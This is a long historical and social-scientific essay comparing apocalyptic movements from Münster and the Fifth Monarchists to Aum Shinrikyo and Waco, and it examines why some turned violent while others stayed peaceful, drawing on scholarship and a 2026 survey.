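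Jan Matthys, a baker from Haarlem, took over many of Hoffman's followers late in 1533. He announced that he was Enoch, one of the two witnesses whom Christians expected before the end, and that the waiting was over. He ordered the baptisms to resume and sent out messengers in pairs. Two of them reached the German city of Münster in January 1534. Within about a week, they and the local preachers baptised some 1,400 adults, including the city's leading reformer, Bernhard Rothmann. The Anabaptists won the council election in February. Matthys, by then in the city, wanted to kill everyone who refused baptism, but the new mayor, Bernhard Knipperdolling, persuaded him to drive them out into the snow instead. The prince-bishop, Franz von Waldeck, besieged the city.

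Matthys had predicted that God would deliver Münster at Easter. On Easter Sunday he rode out with a handful of men to attack the besiegers, who killed him. His successor, Jan of Leiden, a young former tailor, had himself proclaimed king in September, as the new David who would rule until Christ came.

Rothmann supplied the theory in *Concerning Vengeance*, a tract he wrote in December 1534. The city smuggled it out to sympathisers in the Netherlands, hoping they would come to its relief. Rothmann accepted that Christ had told his followers to suffer patiently, but argued that this command belonged to an age that had ended. By his reckoning, the period God had fixed for the true church's captivity had just run out. Until then believers had worn the armour of the apostles, which was patience, and now they should put on the armour of David. In the Bible, David fights Israel's wars before his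 son Solomon reigns in peace. Rothmann argued that Christ would be the Solomon of the new kingdom, so a David had to fight first to prepare the way for him.

Rothmann also answered readers who expected God to come down with his angels and punish the wicked himself. He told them that God would come, but that God's servants had to carry out the vengeance first. Müntzer had given the same answer about the stone and the sword. Rothmann and Hoffman agreed that the end was upon them and that the wicked would die in it, but they disagreed about whether ordinary believers should do the killing.

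The nearness of the expected end therefore can't explain why Matthys's followers took up arms when Hoffman's had not. Hoffman's missed deadline may explain more. When 1533 ended, he was in prison and the world was unchanged. People who had given up their safety for his prophecy had reason to listen to someone who said God was waiting for them to act.

The siege also gave the Anabaptists a reason to fight. They first armed themselves in February 1534 amid rumours that the bishop's troops were coming, and by the time Rothmann called for vengeance the city had been under siege for about ten months. A besieged town needed outside help whatever its theology, and its people could hardly surrender to a prince who could lawfully execute them. But self-defence doesn't account for everything in the tract. Rothmann called for the punishment of the godless everywhere, and in the spring of 1535 Anabaptists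 seized a monastery in Friesland and then the town hall in Amsterdam, where no one was besieging them. Both risings failed within days. The bishop's troops took Münster in June, and the following January executioners tortured Jan of Leiden and two others to death and hung their bodies in cages from a church tower. Anabaptists denied any connection with Münster for decades afterward, and in *A Humble and Christian Defense* their Dutch leader Menno Simons condemned its teaching on king, sword and revenge as an abomination.

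### Thomas Venner and King Jesus

The Fifth Monarchists, active in England in the 1650s, also drew on Daniel's prophecy of successive empires. In Daniel 7, four beasts stand for four kingdoms, after which God's saints receive a kingdom that never ends. The group took its name from this fifth kingdom. Its members thought the fourth was Rome, which they believed survived in the Pope and the kings of Europe, and they took Parliament's execution of Charles I in 1649 as a sign that it was falling. Some expected the end around 1656, because they calculated that the Flood had come 1,656 years after the creation. Others expected it in 1666, because 666 is the number of the beast in Revelation.

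For a few months in 1653, the Fifth Monarchists placed their hopes in an assembly of godly men that Oliver Cromwell had summoned. Then the assembly dissolved itself, Cromwell became Lord Protector, and many of them decided that he had stolen Christ's throne. Thomas Venner, a cooper who had lived in Massachusetts, led a congregation that met in Swan Alley in London. At the end of March 1657, Parliament offered Cromwell the crown, and Venner's group, which had been plotting for months, planned to rise on 9 April. Soldiers arrested about twenty of them as they prepared to ride out. The group had printed a manifesto, *A Standard Set Up*, that called for an end to tithes and for a yearly assembly, chosen by "the Lord's freemen", to govern by the laws of the Bible.

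Cromwell imprisoned Venner without trial, but Venner was free again by the time Charles II returned in 1660. That October the new government executed several of the men responsible for the death of Charles I, including Thomas Harrison, the best-known Fifth Monarchist, and put their heads on public display. On Sunday, 6 January 1661, Venner led about fifty armed men from Swan Alley to St Paul's. They asked a passer-by whom he was for, and when he said King Charles they shot him dead. They withdrew to the woods near Highgate, came back three days later and fought soldiers through the streets of the City. Some twenty men died on each side. The diarist Samuel Pepys wrote that Londoners had believed there were at least 500 rebels but there turned out to be about 31, and he recorded their battle cry as "The King Jesus, and the heads upon the gates".

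Their second manifesto, *A Door of Hope*, explains why such a small group thought the attempt worth making. After winning in England, they planned to go on to France, Spain, Germany and Rome, and to keep fighting until they had destroyed Babylon, their name for the whole corrupt order. Venner is said to have assured them that no weapon would harm them and that one of them would chase a thousand, a promise from the Old Testament. At his trial he said that Jesus, not he, had led the rising. The government hanged him outside his meeting house on 19 January.

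The first rising came soon after Cromwell was offered the crown in 1657, and the second came soon after the executions of 1660. Venner's followers interpreted these events through prophecy. They believed the kingdom already belonged to Christ, so Cromwell and Charles were usurpers and rebelling against them was loyalty to Christ. But the Book of Daniel was unclear about whether the saints should rebel. In the English Bible of the time, the saints "take the kingdom" in one verse, and in another the kingdom "shall be given" to them. Someone who expected the change that same year could read the passage as an order to fight or as a reason to stay at home, and most Fifth Monarchists stayed at home both times. Venner's followers had also lived through a war in which Parliament's preachers quoted the biblical curse on Meroz, a town that failed to come to God's help in battle, so they knew the idea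 that standing aside could be a sin long before Venner asked them to rebel.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese police investigated Aum Shinrikyo so thoroughly after 1995 that researchers can compare its killings with its prophecies date by date. The dates do not support a simple account in which fear of the end came first and violence followed.

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind man who had lost his licence to sell herbal medicines, founded Aum in 1984 to teach yoga and meditation. *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (Wessinger, 2000) recounts that in 1985 he said a god had appointed him to lead divine armies and build Shambhala, a kingdom of spiritually advanced people. His 1987 prophecy was an example of avertive apocalypticism. He predicted a nuclear war between 1999 and 2003 but promised that Aum could prevent it by opening centres abroad and recruiting 30,000 renunciants, members who gave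 up their families and property. Aum recruited only about 1,200 of them.

The killing began while Asahara was still teaching this. In 1988 a member died when others forced him into cold water as a spiritual exercise. Aum was applying for legal status as a religion, so its leaders hid the death. Another member, Shuji Taguchi, wanted to leave and might have told the police, and in February 1989 devotees strangled him. That November they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and their 14-month-old son. Aum sold Asahara's blood for followers to drink, claiming that Kyoto University had tested it and found unique DNA. Sakamoto had been about to reveal that the university had done no such test.

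Asahara justified the killings with a teaching called *poa*, a term from Tibetan Buddhism that, by Wessinger's account, he misused. He taught that people who rejected him were accumulating bad karma and would be reborn in hell or as animals. Killing them on the guru's orders stopped them from accumulating more and sent them to a higher world. He admitted that ordinary people would see this as murder, but said that an enlightened person could see the victim's karma and know that the death would benefit both killer and victim. This argument depends on the belief that one man can see what nobody else can check, and it would work just as well if the world were never going to end.

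In 1990 Aum ran 25 candidates for parliament, including Asahara, to spread his warnings. They campaigned in masks of his face and sang his name repeatedly. All of them lost, Asahara received 1,783 votes, and the press mocked them for months. He then gathered about 1,000 followers on the island of Ishigaki and told them that Aum would stop trying to save everyone and concentrate on its own members, who would survive in communes with shelters and inherit the earth. The election can't be the only cause, because his thinking had been growing darker since he read the Book of Revelation in 1988, but it gave him public proof that Japan would not listen. By then he had ordered Aum's scientists to develop weapons of mass destruction.

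Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, moved the date of armageddon closer as the group's troubles grew. In 1992 he expected it in 1999. A book the following year put it in 1997, and another, published 18 days before the attack on the Tokyo subway, put it in 1995. Wessinger thinks he probably brought the date forward to attract recruits and keep existing members committed. The earlier date put him under pressure, because he claimed to be an infallible Buddha and one failed prophecy would have discredited him. His scientists therefore set about making armageddon happen. Asahara had created some of the group's urgency himself, and some of its violence served to protect his prophecy.

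On 27 June 1994 Aum members released nerve gas in Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the group, killing seven people and injuring about 600. On 20 March 1995 they released nerve gas on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing twelve people and injuring more than 5,000. These are Wessinger's figures from 2000, and some victims have since died of their injuries. The police concluded that Aum had killed 31 people since 1988.

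Accounts of the motive for the subway attack differ. According to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002), a threat assessment written in December 1999, Aum hoped to start a world war and so fulfil its prophecy. Wessinger says that it wanted to stop a police raid. The timing and location of the attack support her account. Police had leaked word of a raid planned for 20 March, journalists were already waiting outside Aum's headquarters, and the trains were due to meet at the station nearest to the National Police Agency. In Matsumoto, too, the targets were officials who threatened the group. The Canadian explanation fits the weapons programme better than the attack, because Aum began making the weapons in response to a prophecy but used them when it faced a police raid.

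### The steps they shared

| Step | Müntzer | Münster | Venner | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The time is now | The harvest has begun | The church's captivity is over | The fourth monarchy is falling | Armageddon is coming in 1999, then 1997, then 1995 |
| Believers are the appointed agents | The princes, and then the rebels | The saints in David's armour | The saints who "take the kingdom" | Devotees acting on the guru's orders |
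| Ordinary law has lapsed | Rulers who fail God lose the sword | The age of patience has ended | Christ is the only lawful king | The guru sees beyond human judgment |
| Opponents are beyond saving | The godless have no right to live | Those who refuse baptism deserve vengeance | The existing order is Babylon | Only death can rescue them |
| Delay is a sin | A truce would be a false peace | Believers must not wait for the angels | God curses those who stand aside | Little sign of this |

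The nearness of the end matters most to the justifications in the first and third rows. Müntzer and Rothmann both accepted a Christian rule against killing, and both said that it had been binding until recently. A date allowed them to break the rule without renouncing it. Yudkowsky's rule against seizing power for the greater good is meant to exclude a similar exception for emergencies, though theirs was supposed to be in the Bible already. Asahara did not need a date, and Venner relied less on one because a usurper has no right to the throne at any time.

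A short deadline also makes it harder to see opponents as open to persuasion. *Millenarianism*, an online notebook entry begun in 1997, notes that believers tend to see everyone outside the group as a tool of the devil, which makes peaceful coexistence hard to imagine as the last battle approaches. With decades left, a preacher might still hope to convert them. But a deadline has this effect only if believers have already divided people into good and evil. As *poa* shows, killers can even believe they are doing their victims a kindness.

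The belief that a movement's members are appointed to use force is separate from the belief about when the end will come. Hoffman expected the end as soon as Matthys did but gave his followers nothing violent to do. The appointment also came with a promise of victory. Müntzer's followers were promised that three of them need not fear a hundred thousand, and Venner's that one of them would chase a thousand. Luther mocked Müntzer for promising to catch the enemy's bullets in his sleeve. In the model of force against cooperation, such a promise raises the chance that force will succeed from almost nothing to near certainty. On that assumption, attacking an army with a few dozen men is a reasonable bet, but without it, no deadline could have made the attack reasonable, however short.

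The Canadian Security Intelligence Service drew up its own list of beliefs to help officials recognise dangerous groups ahead of the year 2000. The list includes imminence, which the Service describes as pressure to act at once in order to be saved. This covers the first step and part of the last. The list also includes dualism, the division of the world into good and evil camps, which prepares people to think their opponents are beyond saving. Another belief on the list is that the group is a persecuted elect. All four movements believed this, and except in Aum's case the persecution was mostly real, but a persecuted elect may only want to defend itself or hide. The Service treats freedom from ordinary law as a trait of charismatic leaders and leaves it off the list. That seems right for Asahara, but Müntzer and Rothmann based their case for this freedom on texts that readers could look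 up, so they could persuade people who had never met them.

Determinism is the weakest of these explanations, because a group certain of winning the final battle also has a good reason to wait. The Service reasons that such a group may feel it has no choice but to start the battle, but Hoffman used the same certainty to argue for waiting. Müntzer and Rothmann had to argue at length against readers who thought God would act without their help. Asahara told his followers until about 1990 that the catastrophe could be prevented, and they began killing while he was still saying so.

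The remaining item, salvation through conflict, comes closest to what separated Matthys from Hoffman, because it makes believers' salvation depend on fighting. The Service applies it to the Order of the Solar Temple, a group in Switzerland and Quebec that expected an ecological apocalypse and thought its members would repopulate the earth. More than fifty members died in 1994 in what the Service describes as a mass suicide. The Service concludes that the public would have been in serious danger if members had believed that fighting an enemy would save them.

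The Service also cited an estimate that about 400 groups worldwide expected a catastrophe around the year 2000. In March 2000, hundreds of members of an apocalyptic movement in Uganda died, many of them apparently murdered by its leaders. If the estimate was even roughly right, nearly all the other groups killed no one around that date.

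## What separated the restrained movements from the violent ones?

Most movements that expect the end of the world never hurt anyone. The historian Moojan Momen says this of "the vast majority" in *Millennialism and Violence?* (2017), a Religious Studies Project discussion among four scholars. The sociologist Eileen Barker, another of the four, denies that millenarianism is necessarily connected with violence and points out that many such movements are pacifist. Jehovah's Witnesses have seen several predicted dates for the end pass since 1914, and they have gone to prison in many countries rather than fight. Barker notes that the Witnesses the Nazis sent to Auschwitz could have avoided it by agreeing to obey the state.

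J. Gordon Melton, a historian of American religion, made the same point to Wessinger several times when she began studying the violent cases. He and the sociologist David Bromley counted about twenty new religions involved in multiple killings or suicides in the late twentieth century. In the early 1970s critics alleged that various new religions were about to turn violent, but *New Religious Movements* describes these warnings as largely unfounded. Scholars began to take the danger seriously after more than 900 people died in 1978 at Jonestown, the settlement founded by the American preacher Jim Jones in Guyana.

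Even the violent groups rarely attack the public. Barker says nearly all the harm falls on their own members, and most of the rest on people they know and dislike. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on strangers in the Tokyo subway was an exception.

### The problem with studying only violent groups

According to Robbins and Anthony, two American scholars of volatile religious movements, almost all violent religious sects hold apocalyptic beliefs. This does not show that such beliefs make a sect violent, because violent sects may be only a tiny share of those that expect the end. To find out what causes the violence, researchers have to compare violent groups with peaceful ones that believed similar things. One participant in the Religious Studies Project discussion complained that scholars often start out convinced that millenarian movements are unlike other religions, and then study the few cases that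 fit.

*Triggers of Violence in New Religious Movements* (Taylor and Struve, 2012), a study by two US Air Force officers, scored 8 violent and 44 peaceful religions from zero to five on ten attributes. The violent groups averaged 3.9 for strict rules and high commitment, compared with 0.9 for the peaceful ones. They averaged 3.8 against 0.8 for apocalyptic teaching, and 3.6 against 0.75 for isolation. The difference in state repression was small and not statistically significant.

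These scores are weak evidence. The officers assigned them knowing which groups had killed. The largest gap was in "dramatic denouements", which they defined partly as acting out violently, so that measure can hardly explain violence. They also gave the Branch Davidians, whom federal agents besieged for 51 days, two out of five for repression, while Scientology got four. Their finding that repression has little effect deserves little trust.

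The officers then grouped the religions by similarity and found a cluster of thirteen, seven of them violent and six peaceful. They concluded that a new religion in this cluster has at least an even chance of turning violent. But about one in seven religions in their sample was violent, probably far more than in the world at large. If the real figure is one in a hundred, a new religion in this cluster would have about a 6% chance of turning violent.

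### Believers who expected the end and did not fight

The closest comparison with Münster comes from its survivors. After the city fell in 1535, some Dutch Anabaptists followed Jan van Batenburg, who taught that the time for repentance was over and that believers should keep punishing the godless. His followers plundered churches and murdered people, and some bands continued for decades after his execution in 1538. Other Dutch Anabaptists followed Menno Simons, who left the Catholic priesthood in January 1536. His brother had probably died the year before with the Anabaptists who seized a monastery in Friesland.

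Both men took over what remained of Melchior Hoffman's movement, and the authorities hunted both. Menno rejected Bernhard Rothmann's claim that a new David had to fight before Christ could reign. He answered that Christ was himself the promised David, so nobody else could claim the role, and that Christians had only spiritual weapons. He still thought he was living in the last days, but he set no date.

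This comparison doesn't hold urgency constant. Menno's followers may have been peaceful because they no longer expected the end at any moment, or they may have stopped predicting dates for it because they had seen what such predictions led to. They had also just watched an armed uprising fail completely, which would discourage most people whatever they believed.

The Quakers had to distance themselves from Thomas Venner quickly. After his rising in London in January 1661, the government arrested more than 4,000 of them, since they too were radicals who talked about the kingdom of Christ. On 21 January, two days after Venner's execution, George Fox and eleven other Quakers issued a declaration to Charles II. They wrote that the spirit of Christ would never move them to fight with outward weapons, "neither for the kingdom of Christ, nor for the kingdoms of this world".

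The Quakers had an obvious practical reason to renounce violence in their declaration. Many early Quakers had served in Parliament's army, and as late as 1659 some were ready to serve again. But Quakers kept to the declaration through the next three decades, while the authorities jailed thousands of them for holding meetings. Their reasoning also ruled out Müntzer's and Rothmann's argument that the rule against killing had lapsed. They wrote that the spirit of Christ was "not changeable" and would not forbid something as evil at one time and command it at another. They believed that Christ's kingdom was arriving, mainly within people, but held that the rule applied whatever the date.

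The Millerites, unlike the Mennonites and Quakers, were waiting for a particular day. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return around 1843. In the summer of 1844 his followers settled on 22 October, and tens of thousands of Americans believed them. Some left their crops in the fields and closed their shops. Mobs broke up some of their meetings. On the day, the Millerites gathered to pray, and when nothing happened many wept.

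The Millerites are the clearest case of a short deadline not being enough to lead people to use force. They could count the days, and they were as certain as Müntzer had been. But they expected Christ to do everything, so they had nothing to gain by using force.

Some of them later decided the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven. They became the Seventh-day Adventists, whose members have often refused to carry weapons in war. The Branch Davidians who died at Waco came from a splinter group of the Adventists, so one tradition of reading Daniel and Revelation led some believers to wait quietly and others to buy guns.

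In Iran, one movement went from fighting to renouncing holy war within about fifteen years. In 1844 a young merchant took the title of the Báb, and he later claimed to be the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expected to lead an army to victory. Momen, who is a Bahá'í, says the Báb worked hard to defuse this expectation. Then the government locked him in a fortress in the far north-west, where he could no longer guide his followers. They fought the shah's troops in several places between 1848 and 1850, the year the government executed the Báb. Momen considers the Báb's removal one of the main causes of the violence.

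One of the Báb's followers, Bahá'u'lláh, announced in 1863 that he was the figure the Báb had foretold, and he abolished holy war. The Bahá'ís have kept to this ban through repeated persecution. They also believed the promised redeemer had already come, so nobody needed to conquer anything to prepare for him. Like the Mennonites, they remembered a recent and total defeat.

Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group that moved to Garland, Texas, is a useful test because it looked dangerous in early 1998. Its leader, Hon-Ming Chen, predicted that God would use flying saucers to rescue believers from a nuclear war in 1999. He taught that devils possessed 90% of the people in East Asia. He announced that God would appear on Channel 18 at midnight on 25 March and in person at a house on Ridgedale Drive on 31 March. Heaven's Gate, a California group that also hoped to leave in a spacecraft, had committed mass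 suicide the year before, and reporters wondered whether Chen's followers would do the same.

Chen had told reporters to regard the second prediction as nonsense if God did not appear on television, and he repeated this when the broadcast failed. Wessinger suspects that Chen added the television date to give himself a way out. On 31 March he told the small crowd that God was present in all of them, so they could meet God by shaking their own hands. He then offered to let his followers stone or crucify him, and they declined. About half of them went home to Taiwan because of visa problems, and the rest moved to New York State to wait for 1999. The group later dwindled without harming anyone.

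The police also responded sensibly to Chen Tao. They consulted Lonnie Kliever, a scholar of religion, helped him interview the believers, and limited the crowd. But the group's teaching opposed suicide, so we can't tell from this case how much the police contributed to the peaceful outcome.

### Waco and Montana

The authorities' role is easier to see in two American standoffs. On 28 February 1993, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms tried to storm the Branch Davidians' home near Waco without knocking. They had a warrant to arrest the leader, David Koresh, and to search for illegally converted machine guns. Four agents and six Davidians died in the shooting.

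The FBI took over the next day, and within 24 days its negotiators had persuaded 21 children and 14 adults to come out. But Wessinger reports that whenever adults left, the FBI's tactical team punished those who remained. It cut off the electricity, shone bright lights at the building at night, played deafening sounds and wrecked the Davidians' vehicles with tanks. The Davidians had long believed that "Babylon" would attack them, so each new punishment strengthened their trust in Koresh's reading of the Bible.

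In mid-April Koresh promised to surrender once he had written a commentary on the seven seals of the Book of Revelation. Two scholars of religion who had tried to find a reading of the prophecy that would allow him to come out believed him, but FBI commanders thought he was stalling. On 19 April the FBI sent in tanks to fill the building with tear gas. About six hours later fires broke out, and 76 people died, 29 of them children or teenagers. An official inquiry concluded that Davidians had lit the fires. Wessinger thinks they probably did so after a tank had sprayed gas into the room where mothers and young children were sheltering. An earlier prophet of the group had predicted that a baptism of fire would purify them. By then Koresh could escape the gas only by running away, which would have discredited him as a prophet.

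Three years later the FBI surrounded the Montana Freemen, an armed group that regarded the federal government as satanic and waged what it called paper warfare against it. The Freemen's beliefs were more threatening than the Davidians', because they hoped a gunfight with federal agents would set off a second American Revolution, whereas Koresh taught that his followers would join the final battle after God had started it. This time the FBI kept its distance, kept negotiating, and asked scholars for advice. It let one of the Freemen visit their jailed leader to discuss terms. The standoff ended without any deaths after 81 days, when the Freemen surrendered without having to renounce their cause.

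Wessinger was one of the scholars who advised the FBI, so she is not a neutral judge of its success. The two standoffs also began differently. Agents had arrested two of the Freemen's leaders without firing a shot, whereas ten people were dead at Waco before the siege began, and those inside had reason to fear prison and another assault. Still, the comparison shows that people with a theology of armed revolution can end a standoff peacefully, and that a group can end up in a massacre even if its leader left it to God to begin the violence.

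### Explanations from inside and outside the group

Wessinger sorts groups involved in violence by who starts it and why. Outsiders attack an assaulted group because they think it is dangerous. Members of a fragile group start the violence because internal troubles and outside opposition threaten what she calls their ultimate concern, the goal that matters most to them. A revolutionary movement attacks because its members believe they must overthrow the existing order. A group can fit more than one category or move from one to another. She puts the Davidians in the assaulted category and suggests that they became fragile in their last eighteen minutes.

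Aum had revolutionary plans, but Wessinger treats it as fragile at the time it killed, because it killed to protect its guru and his prophecies. Jonestown was fragile because it was short of money, important members had left, and Jones was behaving erratically. When a visiting congressman left with some defectors, the residents killed him and others, and then their children and themselves. Wessinger believes they wanted above all to keep the community together.

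These categories describe a group at the moment of violence, so they are better for explaining violence afterwards than for predicting it. Wessinger offers thirteen worrying characteristics for prediction. Several concern beliefs, such as dividing people into good and evil so sharply that outsiders no longer seem human, expecting conflict, or believing in conspiracies against the group. Others concern the leader, who may be seen as the only route to salvation, set impossible goals, control all news from outside, or give members new names and rearrange their marriages. She also worries when a group retreats to an isolated refuge, stops seeking converts, makes it very hard to leave, or repeats small acts of violence that become more severe. The remaining characteristics combine a sense of persecution with a belief in reincarnation or in a true home on another planet. Either belief can make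 life on earth seem less worth preserving.

Her list of reassuring characteristics has only four entries: hostile opponents are not attacking the group; it answers questions and cooperates with investigators; its members take part in the surrounding community; and it still tries to win converts, without preaching hatred or revolution. She found the last three in the Church Universal and Triumphant, whose members had tried to avert nuclear war by chanting. Some of them bought weapons illegally, and in March 1990 many went into underground shelters in Montana. When no war came, they went home. The episode ended peacefully for people who thought human action could prevent the catastrophe, although the action they had in mind was mostly prayer.

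Wessinger warns in capital letters that having many of the worrying traits does not predict violence. She drew up her list of traits from seven groups, five of which ended in deaths, so it has the selection problem described above. Still, among the seven, the Branch Davidians, Aum and the Solar Temple all moved the expected end closer when they felt persecuted, and she treats a shrinking deadline as a sign of how threatened a group feels. Conflict can therefore produce urgency, so when violence follows a short deadline, an earlier conflict may have caused both.

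Lorne Dawson, a Canadian sociologist, thinks that violence comes partly from charismatic leaders who fail to manage recurring crises of authority. A charismatic leader has authority only while followers believe in his extraordinary powers, so he has to keep proving them. Walliss, in *Charisma, Volatility and Violence*, tested the idea on six groups and found that most had a damaged reputation, an exposed fraud, or a leader in failing health, and some had all three.

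The Order of the Solar Temple had all of these problems. One of its leaders, Luc Jouret, brought in much of its income and many of its members by lecturing on New Age subjects, until a conviction for trying to buy an illegal gun with a silencer ruined his reputation. The other, Joseph Di Mambro, was seriously ill. In 1990 his son discovered that he had faked the appearances of spiritual "masters" at ceremonies, using props such as a sword with a nine-volt battery taped to the hilt. Members left and asked for their money back. The group had once hoped to survive an ecological catastrophe on farms in Canada, but it began to teach that believers should leave the earth before the catastrophe came.

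In Uganda, the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God predicted that the world would end in 1992, then in 1995, then on the last day of 1999, and then on 17 March 2000. After the third prediction failed, members who had given up their property demanded refunds. A leader had the names of discontented members written down, and witnesses said that those who complained went to a meeting and never came back. About 780 people died in the spring of 2000.

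Thomas Robbins gives several reasons why leaders of apocalyptic sects are volatile. No rules or traditions restrain them, they may see their followers as extensions of themselves, and they often have no friends who will contradict them. When a senior member leaves, the leader may take it as a personal disaster. But Walliss concedes that many religious leaders are in this position and never hurt anyone, and he concludes that a crisis of authority usually turns into violence only when it combines with other pressures.

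David Bromley puts more weight on the relationship between a group and its opponents. He describes conflict as moving from latent tension to open dispute and then to an intense struggle in which each side organises against the other. At any stage, either side can accommodate the other, withdraw or fight on. The last stage, a "dramatic denouement", comes when at least one side decides that the other threatens its existence and that only a final reckoning can resolve the conflict. The group may then attack or commit collective suicide. *Cults, Religion, and Violence*, by Bromley and Melton, therefore treats violence as a process between two parties. At a 2002 conference, Bromley said that objective measures predict violence poorly because so much depends on whether a group believes it is under attack (Cimino 2002, *Violence and new religions*).

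In *Religion and Violence* (Hall, 2001), the sociologist John R. Hall argues that former members and worried relatives usually drive the escalation by campaigning against a group, and that violence becomes more likely if they win over reporters and officials. Barker calls the escalation "deviance amplification". Each side does something slightly worse than before, which gives the other an excuse to do the same. Hall doesn't think apocalyptic belief alone explains extreme violence in groups that began peacefully, but he makes an exception for groups such as al-Qaeda, which accept only victory or martyrdom from the start.

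Walliss examined the same cases and concluded that outside opposition is neither necessary nor sufficient for violence. Opposition explains Waco well, but Heaven's Gate faced little of it when 39 members killed themselves in 1997. Their leader, Marshall Applewhite, wrongly believed he was dying of cancer and had taught them that nobody else could take them to heaven. The Ugandan deaths also seem to have had mainly internal causes. The disagreement over Aum is partly about timing. The media and angry relatives campaigned against the group, but its members had killed one of their own before the campaign became serious.

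### Which factors separate the cases?

| Factor | Where it fits | Clear exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Believers think they must use force themselves | Müntzer, Münster and Venner fought; the Mennonites, Quakers and Millerites did not | The Freemen thought so but surrendered |
| Isolation | Jonestown, Aum, Heaven's Gate | Venner's group lived in the middle of London; the Hutterites, another Anabaptist group, have lived apart in peace for centuries |
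| Dependence on one leader | Jonestown, Aum, Heaven's Gate | Chen Tao stayed peaceful; the Bábís fought after they lost contact with theirs |
| A failing goal | Aum, the Solar Temple, the Ugandan movement | The Millerites and Jehovah's Witnesses |
| Persecution | Münster, the Bábís, Waco | The Mennonites, Quakers and Bahá'ís |
| No room to revise a prophecy | Aum | The Ugandan movement revised its date three times and then killed |
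| No lawful way to pursue the aim | Venner | The Mennonites, who faced execution; Aum, which ran for parliament |

Beliefs about who should use force best separate the groups that attacked outsiders to bring about a new world from those that did not. Hoffman's followers differed from Matthys's, and the Quakers from Venner's men, more clearly on this than on anything else. But this explanation is nearly circular, because people who think God wants them to fight are more likely to fight. It also does little to explain groups that kill themselves, such as Heaven's Gate, which had no plan to conquer anyone.

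The beliefs can also change quickly, as they did among the Dutch Anabaptists between 1533 and 1534. The Mennonites, Quakers and Bahá'ís made a change toward violence harder by adopting a permanent rule against fighting for the kingdom of God. A group that is peaceful only because it believes the time to fight has not yet come has no such protection. The Branch Davidians, for example, were not planning an attack in 1993 but expected to fight beside God one day.

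Isolation and dependence on one leader look important in the late twentieth-century cases and much less so in the earlier ones. Müntzer's readers and Venner's congregation, for example, could hear other opinions every day. An isolated group may also have withdrawn because it was already in conflict with its neighbours. Dependence on a leader is dangerous mainly when he wants violence or when his position is collapsing. A leader who wants peace can hold followers back, as Momen believes the Báb did until the government cut him off from them. Officials who arrest such a leader may remove the main restraint on his followers.

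Of the explanations for violence, persecution has the most exceptions. Some of the most persecuted movements in Christianity and Islam are among the most peaceful. Persecution matters most when a group is already armed and expects an attack, as at Waco, because the authorities then appear to fulfill the group's prophecy. A siege also prevents escape. The Mennonites could flee from one town to another, but the people in Münster and at Waco could leave only by surrendering to those they thought were serving Satan.

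A failing goal explains the timing of several disasters, but nearly every millenarian movement faces one, since the predicted end has not come. What the group does next seems to matter more. Chen and the Adventists changed the meaning of their prophecies. Asahara could do so less easily because he claimed to be infallible. The Ugandan leaders had revised their dates repeatedly, but they could not give back their followers' money. Revising a prophecy therefore helps only if the leader and followers can live with the new version. People who have sold their homes or broken with their families have less reason to accept that the end may be decades away.

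A short deadline makes this problem worse because the prophecy fails sooner and in public. It also encourages believers to give up things they will later need. The Millerites had given up a good deal by October 1844, but nobody had told them they could make the prophecy true by their own efforts, and they went home when it failed.

Having a lawful way to pursue the aim had a less consistent effect. Müntzer appealed to the princes before he turned to the peasants, and the Fifth Monarchists had hopes of Cromwell's assembly before Venner took up arms. In both cases, force came after attempts to work through those in power had failed. Aum's violence began before its defeat at the polls in 1990, since its members had murdered a lawyer and his family three months earlier. The Mennonites had no lawful way to practise their faith in most of Europe and did not fight for one. But for people who already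 believe in fighting, a way out that lets them keep their cause can make a difference. The FBI gave the Freemen one in 1996, but it sent tanks against Koresh while he was still working on his commentary.

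## Do people who expect the end soon support more extreme measures?

Most people who expect the end of the world never join a movement, so historians seldom hear of them, but psychologists can ask them what they would support. In the most direct attempt, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) found that Americans who felt the end was near more strongly supported extreme measures against global dangers, which ranged from a huge budget to a revolution. But so did Americans who thought the end would be a good thing.

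### The survey by Billet and colleagues

Earlier studies had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Matthew Billet, a psychologist now at the University of California, Irvine, doubted that this belief always makes people give up on the future, because some doomsday movements have started revolutions while others waited passively. In six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, he and his colleagues developed a 25-item questionnaire that measures five separate beliefs. It asks how near the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad.

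They then surveyed 1,409 American adults in mid-2025, chosen to include Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They registered their hypothesis and analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result. Each participant read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and said how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it.

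Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, quotes the paper's three extreme actions: devoting 10% of American GDP to the risk, imposing martial law, and "completely overthrowing the current government and social order". The first is about three times what the United States spends on its armed forces, but requires no more coercion than any other tax. Martial law is coercion by the state. Overthrowing the government is the only one that no government could order, and it comes closest to what Müntzer and Venner wanted.

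| Belief about the end | Support for extreme action |
|---|---|
| It is near | More |
| Humans will cause it | More |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Less |
| The respondent has some influence over it | More |
| It will turn out to be a good thing | More |

The second and third rows fit the historical difference between believers who acted and believers who waited for God. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* quotes Billet as saying that people who expect the end soon "care deeply" about the future, contrary to earlier research suggesting that they care less about it. Most people who fear an AI catastrophe think that it is near, that humans would cause it and that human action could still prevent it. Each of those beliefs was associated with more support for extreme action.

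The last row puzzled the researchers because someone who welcomes the end has little reason to prevent it, and these participants were also more willing to tolerate the risks. The researchers checked whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking explained the result, and neither did. Two other factors might partly explain it, though neither has much to do with urgency. One question was about overthrowing the social order, which might appeal to a person who expects a better world after this one, whatever the danger. Some people also tend to agree with questionnaire statements whatever their content, which would make them look both tolerant of a risk and eager to fight it.

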